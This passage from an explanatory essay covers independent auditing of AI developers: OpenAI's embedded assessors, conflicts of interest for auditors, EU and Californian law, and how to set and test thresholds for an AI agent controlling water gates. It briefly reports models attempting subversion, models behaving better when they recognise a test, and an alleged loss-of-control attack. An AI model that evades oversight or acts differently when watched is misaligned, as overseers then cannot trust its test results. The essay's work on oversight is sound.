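| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with limits on which staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run, but has a narrower scope than in its proposal |
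| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

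The limits on conversations with employees may matter most. Suppose three of 300 relevant employees know about a hidden problem, and OpenAI approves 20 people for interview. The chance of including at least one of the three would be about 19 per cent if OpenAI picked the 20 at random, and zero if it picked them to avoid the problem. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but they have to know whom to ask for.

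Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to withhold confidential information, but not to withhold a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A narrow scope can also make claims easier to test. Apollo, for example, will assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is specific enough for evidence to refute. But Anthropic's terms with METR suggest that much broader access is practical. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed say its arrangement makes information easy to hide. They have a grievance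 against the company, but they also have inside knowledge of it.

### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

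Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use the energy company Enron as a warning about conflicts of interest. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie add that assessors may hold shares in a developer or hope to work for one later.

One experiment has tested what happens when the client no longer chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than those hired by factories to report falsely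 that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories assigned to them polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

A levy on AI developers could pay for a similar fund, from which a regulator would assign assessors. But random assignment requires a good supply of assessors, and METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Deciding whether an agent is hiding something is also much harder than measuring pollution in a chimney, so two assessors could honestly disagree.

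METR charges no fees. It is funded mainly by donations, raising about $71 million in six months, and refuses money from AI companies and their employees. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) notes that it employs former staff of the companies it assesses and gets large amounts of free model use from them. Those former employees know where to look for problems, and that knowledge is hard to replace. The greater weakness is that METR has no right of access to the companies. Where access is voluntary, a company could withdraw it after a harsh report.

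### What the law adds

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent auditors. OpenAI says its four new assessments support that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that narrowed an assessment until it was useless would face only bad publicity. In May, when the government was considering a plan to review models before release, Hatheway objected that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

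The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems in high-risk uses. These uses include safety components in the water supply, so the Act would probably cover an agent that controlled reservoir gates. The developer must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Riskier and more autonomous systems require stronger oversight.

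The Act contains no figure for accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards. For most high-risk uses, including water supply, the developer checks its own compliance and pays for the check. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies. An amendment this year delayed the duties for these systems until December 2027.

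The Act covers operational decisions better than strategic ones. If the city used one agent to open gates and another to decide which ten-year contracts to sign, the second might not count as a safety component, even though its mistakes could leave the city short of water for longer. Agents that AI developers use internally are also only partly covered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets European and Californian rules, applies to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

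California's legislature has considered letting private bodies certify AI systems. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would license these bodies, and each would propose its own way of measuring and limiting risk. Developers would have a reason to stay certified, because certification would give them some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. But if several bodies competed for developers' business, they would have a reason to be lenient. The attorney general could revoke a body's licence, but to detect leniency the state would need much of the expertise it was hoping the private bodies would provide.

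A second Californian bill, AB 1405, focused on the auditors. Its 2025 version would require them to enrol with a state agency and allow people to report them for misconduct. That would discourage dishonest auditing, but it would not set the score an agent needs, so an honest auditor could still apply a bad threshold.

Courts may hold developers liable where no one has set a threshold. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A judgement could make developers more careful, but it would come after the harm and might depend on what seemed reasonable at the time.

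### Separating the jobs

For the water agent, the city should separate three jobs that an AI developer now often does itself. The council would have to set the threshold before it saw any results. An outside laboratory would measure the agent. The waterworks would supply data but have no vote, because it would save money if the agent passed. If the laboratory could also change the threshold, it would be under pressure to pass a popular agent that had narrowly failed.

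One drawback of separating threshold-setting from testing is that a council that knows little about testing might demand an error rate of 0.001 per cent, which nobody could confirm. The council should therefore ask the laboratory and the developer what can be measured before it decides, much as IDx discussed its trial's thresholds with the FDA.

The test questions should stay secret. An agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. If its developer has seen 150 of the cases and trained the agent on them, that chance rises to 22 per cent. Repeated attempts can also reveal which answers the examiner wants, so the laboratory needs fresh cases for each attempt, as well as good security. METR disclosed that attackers stole an access key for public models from it this year and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained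 nothing sensitive.

Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent an agent from recognising it. OpenAI reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were useful for ranking them. But a threshold depends on the actual error rate, and a test can rank agents correctly while getting all their error rates wrong.

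A result should also expire when the system changes. Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials who had considered the earlier version did not know about the change. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the developer specified the change in the original assessment. SB 813 would have required each certifying body to specify which updates needed a new certificate.

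AI models change so often that auditors may struggle to keep up. METR published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November. Anthropic had already released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September, though METR had tested that model separately before release. A city could avoid the problem by keeping the last qualified version of its agent in service until the laboratory had tested the next, but it would lose some improvements and need a supplier willing to maintain an old model.

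A developer should be able to appeal if the laboratory marked a correct release as an error, and the farmers should be able to appeal if the laboratory never tested the agent on a drought. The appeal should go to people who had no part in the original decision, and the agent should keep its existing limits during the appeal. Keeping the test questions secret makes appeals harder, but the laboratory could show disputed cases to the appeal panel and then stop using them in tests.

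Those who bear the risk also need a say in the threshold. The city set its 1 per cent target by dividing the $200 cost of a review by a $20,000 loss. Suppose $5,000 of that loss is the city's wasted water and $15,000 is damage to farmers' fields. If the city counted only its own share, the same calculation would let it tolerate an error rate of 4 per cent. The Act does little for the farmers. Like anyone, they can complain to the authorities that enforce it, but they have no right under it to an explanation of the system's decisions, because that right excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, including water supply.

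The farmers would make the opposite mistake if they set the threshold alone. They would bear the cost of flood damage but not the cost of the engineers, so they would want a person to check every release. Whoever sets the threshold has to count both costs, and the farmers are more likely to accept the result if they can see and challenge the figures.
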